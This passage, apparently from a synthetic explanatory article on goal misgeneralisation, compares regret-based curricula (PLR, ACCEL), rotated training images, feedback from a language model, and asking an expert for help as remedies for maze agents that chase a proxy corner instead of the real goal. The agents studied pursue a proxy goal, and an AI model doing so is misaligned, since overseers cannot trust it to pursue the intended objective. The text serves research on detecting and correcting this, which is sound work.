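The second theorem is weaker for an agent with a partial view, such as MiniGrid's default. If the green square could be in either of two hidden corners, the agent has to search, so some regret is unavoidable compared with an agent that knows where to go. If this unavoidable regret is higher on the worst levels than on the test levels, reducing the test regret below that higher amount doesn't improve the training objective. Giving the agent a view of the whole room avoids this problem.

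### Building a set of high-regret levels

In practice, training can't search every mixture of levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods that keep a buffer of 4,096 levels. The first is a robust form of prioritised level replay (PLR). In some cycles, it draws new levels from the ordinary training mixture, runs the agent on them without training it, and estimates its regret on each level. In other cycles, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates. The levels with the highest estimates stay in the buffer.

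If the agent has learned to go to the corner, PLR should keep the few levels it draws with the cheese elsewhere and train the agent on them repeatedly. But it can only replay levels it has already drawn.

The other method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it trains on and considers adding the new versions to the buffer. In the main experiments, it made 12 small edits to each level, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. The edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make many variants of a level with the cheese outside the corner, but it could not make such a level from one with the cheese in the corner.

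Both methods use the best achievable return to calculate regret. The researchers compared calculating this return exactly with estimating it as the highest return any version of the agent had achieved on that level during training. The exact calculation used shortest paths in the cheese mazes and a comparison of 21,600 possible collection orders in Keys and Chests.

The estimate can miss the levels that matter. If the agent has always gone to the corner on a level and never reached the cheese, its highest and latest returns are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible level. If the agent reaches the cheese once by accident, the estimate rises to nearly 1 and the level can enter the buffer.

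### Where regret-based training worked and failed

In the corner maze, domain randomisation failed with 1% distinguishing levels, but every regret-based method was robust, and some were robust with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest combination and was robust in all three mazes even at 0.001%. At that share, the training mixture would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels over a whole corner-maze run, so ACCEL must have relied heavily on copying and editing them. PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

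These methods took longer to run. A training run in the corner maze took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation, because the program also ran the agent on some levels only to screen them.

All the methods became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer, and none of the main versions could generate such levels if the training mixture had none. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese to a random cell, it filled the buffer with distinguishing levels and trained a robust agent even at $\alpha = 0$. But the designer had to include the right kind of edit. For example, an editor that changes only lava would never reveal that a lava-crossing agent ignores the green square.

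In Keys and Chests, where the estimate of regret was poor, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation and failed to increase the share of distinguishing levels. Suppose an agent could open three chests on a level but has never opened more than one, because it keeps collecting keys. The best possible result is then estimated as one chest, so the level's estimated regret is zero. ACCEL fills the buffer with edited versions of other levels whose estimated regret is wrongly higher. With exact regret, ACCEL worked in this maze too.

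Later work treats regret estimation as an open problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that a bad estimate can favour levels where the agent fails because of randomness, or overlook levels it could learn from. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead scores levels by learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. It cites evidence that two common regret estimates correlate poorly with this score.

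Learnability may work less well for an agent that already has a strong proxy goal. A level where the agent reaches a moved goal in 2% of attempts scores about 0.02, while a level it solves half the time scores 0.25. True regret would rank the moved-goal level higher. Selecting levels by learnability could therefore favour difficult crossings over moved goals until the agent starts reaching some moved goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier research had not tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation.

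### Remedies that need something else

Some designers can't move the goal in training, or can't give a reward when it moves. Other remedies avoid one of these requirements but make different assumptions:

| Remedy | What it assumes | Could it help if every training goal is in one corner? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated training images | The task stays the same when everything rotates | Probably, for goals in other corners |
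| Feedback from a language model | The agent can run on new levels, and the model can judge its behaviour | Not in the published test |
| Asking for help | An expert is available after training | Yes, but the agent's own goal doesn't change |

#### Rotated training images

Rotating each lava-crossing level by a random multiple of 90 degrees puts the green square in each corner equally often. The image doesn't show where the agent started, so an agent without memory that is halfway across the room has to look for the green square to know which corner to go to, although its heading may give a clue. An agent with memory could instead learn to go to the corner opposite its start, which works on every rotated level but fails when the tester moves the goal to a neighbouring corner.

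Neither agent would practise reaching goals away from the corners. We therefore expect rotation to help much more with corner goals than with randomly placed ones, as in the transformer that has this symmetry built in. With MiniGrid's default view, rotated levels add nothing, because the view turns with the agent.

Compass moves have to turn with the level, as in a rotated test. *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020) makes the same point about a method that turns the image so that the agent always faces up. A move towards the top of that image may be a move to the right in the game, so the program has to convert it before carrying it out.

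Evidence on altering training images is mixed and doesn't come from moved-goal tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that altering images in various ways improved agents' performance on new levels of several Procgen games. Weissenbacher and colleagues caution that this can make an agent overfit to the particular alterations and make its learning targets noisier.

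*A comparison of visual representations for real-world reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that quadrupling the data for a robot with a vacuum gripper by adding 90-degree rotations did not improve performance and made training much longer. The researchers instead converted each situation to a standard orientation, so that the robot didn't have to learn every direction separately. A designer could do the same in the lava crossing by turning each level until the green square is in the bottom-right corner. The agent would then reach goals in all four corners even if it had only learned to go to the bottom right, because the program that turns the levels would find the goal for it.

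#### Feedback from a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* assumes that a designer can watch the agent on new levels but can't reward it there or add those levels to its training. It uses the maze with cheese in a top-right region, with region sizes up to 10. Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the agent's routes and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the response noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

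The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and made 1,800 pairs from 158 of its routes. GPT-4 chose the better route in each pair. It tended to choose whichever route came second, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a second network on these preferences, and it supplied the reward for the last third of the agent's training, which took place on the original levels.

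The method improved performance with random cheese for seven region sizes and made no difference for three. It helped most at size 4 and not at all at size 1, where the cheese is always in the corner. At that size, the final stage of training contains no level where going to the corner differs from going to the cheese, so the new reward has nothing to correct. The paper describes one agent for each method, so the difference at any single region size could be due to the seed.

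In 77% of cases, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. This suggests that a model can give useful feedback on a task it does badly, although many of its judgements will be wrong. In a grid world, the program already detects whether the agent reached the goal, so rewarding the agent directly on the new levels is simpler and more accurate than using a model's feedback.

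Another method continues training on new levels without any reward or feedback. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that learned this way on levels with randomly placed coins. In one example, ACE went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck. The method requires access to test-like levels before the final test, and those levels should not appear in the test itself.

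#### Asking for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) left the training unchanged and let the agent ask an expert for the next move. The agent had trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end of the level. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, was another agent trained with the coin in random positions.

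They first had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next move, and tried five measures of uncertainty. With each measure, the agent did better over 1,000 levels than it did without help. But an agent can be confident about every move towards a wrong goal, and this one usually asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

The researchers then had the agent ask for help when a program detected an unusual observation. This worked better, especially when the program used the agent's internal summary of the image rather than the image itself. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well as the program and clearly better than the uncertainty measures, probably because some requests came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin. Anyone testing a method of asking for help should therefore compare it with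 random requests at the same rate.

To see how much the requests for help could improve, the researchers trained two rules for when to ask, using the test levels themselves. The rule based on the image triggered a request 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule based only on the agent's internal summary triggered requests mainly near ledges, and less often with the coin present than without it. The researchers suggest that the summary doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no rule based on that summary alone can detect when the agent is about to miss the coin.

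In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 19 environments from MiniGrid, Procgen and a robotics simulator. They compared 23 methods of deciding when an expert should take control. No method was consistently best, and all performed much worse than the best possible rule.

They chose among candidate rules by simulating the test on training levels, with the trained agent as the expert and a weaker agent as the one needing help. This could mislead a designer whose agent has learned the wrong goal, because a corner-seeking agent looks like a good expert on lava-crossing levels where the green square is in its usual corner.

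Disagreement between several agents is another possible signal for when to call a person. Kenton and colleagues trained five CoinRun agents with different seeds and used their estimates of future reward to predict falls into lava. With ten training levels, disagreement between the agents helped predict a fall one step ahead, but it helped less when predicting ten steps ahead or when the agents had trained on more levels. In a moved-goal test, the agents might disagree if some go to the green square and others to the old corner. If they all learned to go to the corner, they would agree and no one would be called.

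### Choosing a remedy

The tester should first check whether the agent has learned the wrong goal or lacks a skill, because moving the goal during training may not fix a missing skill. More varied layouts can help with skills. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), Jestel, Bach and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles. Robots trained only with scattered obstacles succeeded in 3.3% of mazes, while those trained on four kinds of layout succeeded in 76.7%. Kenton and colleagues reduced lava deaths in small grids by averaging nine networks and by adding a program that blocks moves it predicts to be fatal. Neither change would teach a corner-seeking agent to look for the green square.

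If the agent has learned the wrong goal, and the designer can move the intended goal and reward the agent for reaching it, placing that goal at random is the best first step. A large share of the levels, such as half, is a reasonable starting point, because 10% was barely enough in two of the mazes. It is also important to keep some of the original levels, because agents that trained only on the unusual levels in Keys and Chests did worse on the ordinary ones.

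Training a new agent is also safer than continuing to train the old one, which might keep its early preferences, as Brown and Young's agents did with colours and shapes. A designer with enough computing time could try both and compare the results.

Regret-based training is the better choice when the designer doesn't know which change will reveal a proxy. The lava crossing is small enough that the best return on every level can be calculated exactly instead of estimated. The editing program should be able to move the goal, the start and the lava. During training, the designer can record the share of levels in the buffer that have a moved goal. If the agent still goes to the old corner and that share isn't rising, the program isn't finding enough of these levels.

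If the designer can't reward the agent on new levels, feedback on its behaviour may help, provided the goal's position varies at least a little in training. If no new levels are available, rotation is worth trying for tasks with rotational symmetry. Asking for help is more suitable when an expert will be present anyway and mistakes would be serious, but the agent may still go to the wrong place whenever it doesn't ask.

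The final test of any remedy should use goal positions that were absent from training and tuning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew the cheese positions in their main test from the same distribution as the distinguishing levels in training. Their results therefore show whether an agent can learn from rare examples, but not whether it will look for cheese in areas where it has never found any. In a separate experiment, they kept the misplaced cheese within a square region around the corner during training and then tested with cheese anywhere. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of region, and the regret-based methods succeeded only in some cases.

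In the lava crossing, a designer could keep training goals out of the 3 × 3 blocks of cells in the top-right and bottom-left corners. The designer can then use tests with goals in the bottom-left block to choose the share of moved goals, the network and the length of training. The top-right block is equally hard to reach on average, because the levels are symmetrical, and the designer should use it only for the final test. If the designer changes the training again in response to the result, that block has become part of the tuning, and the next final test needs new goal positions.
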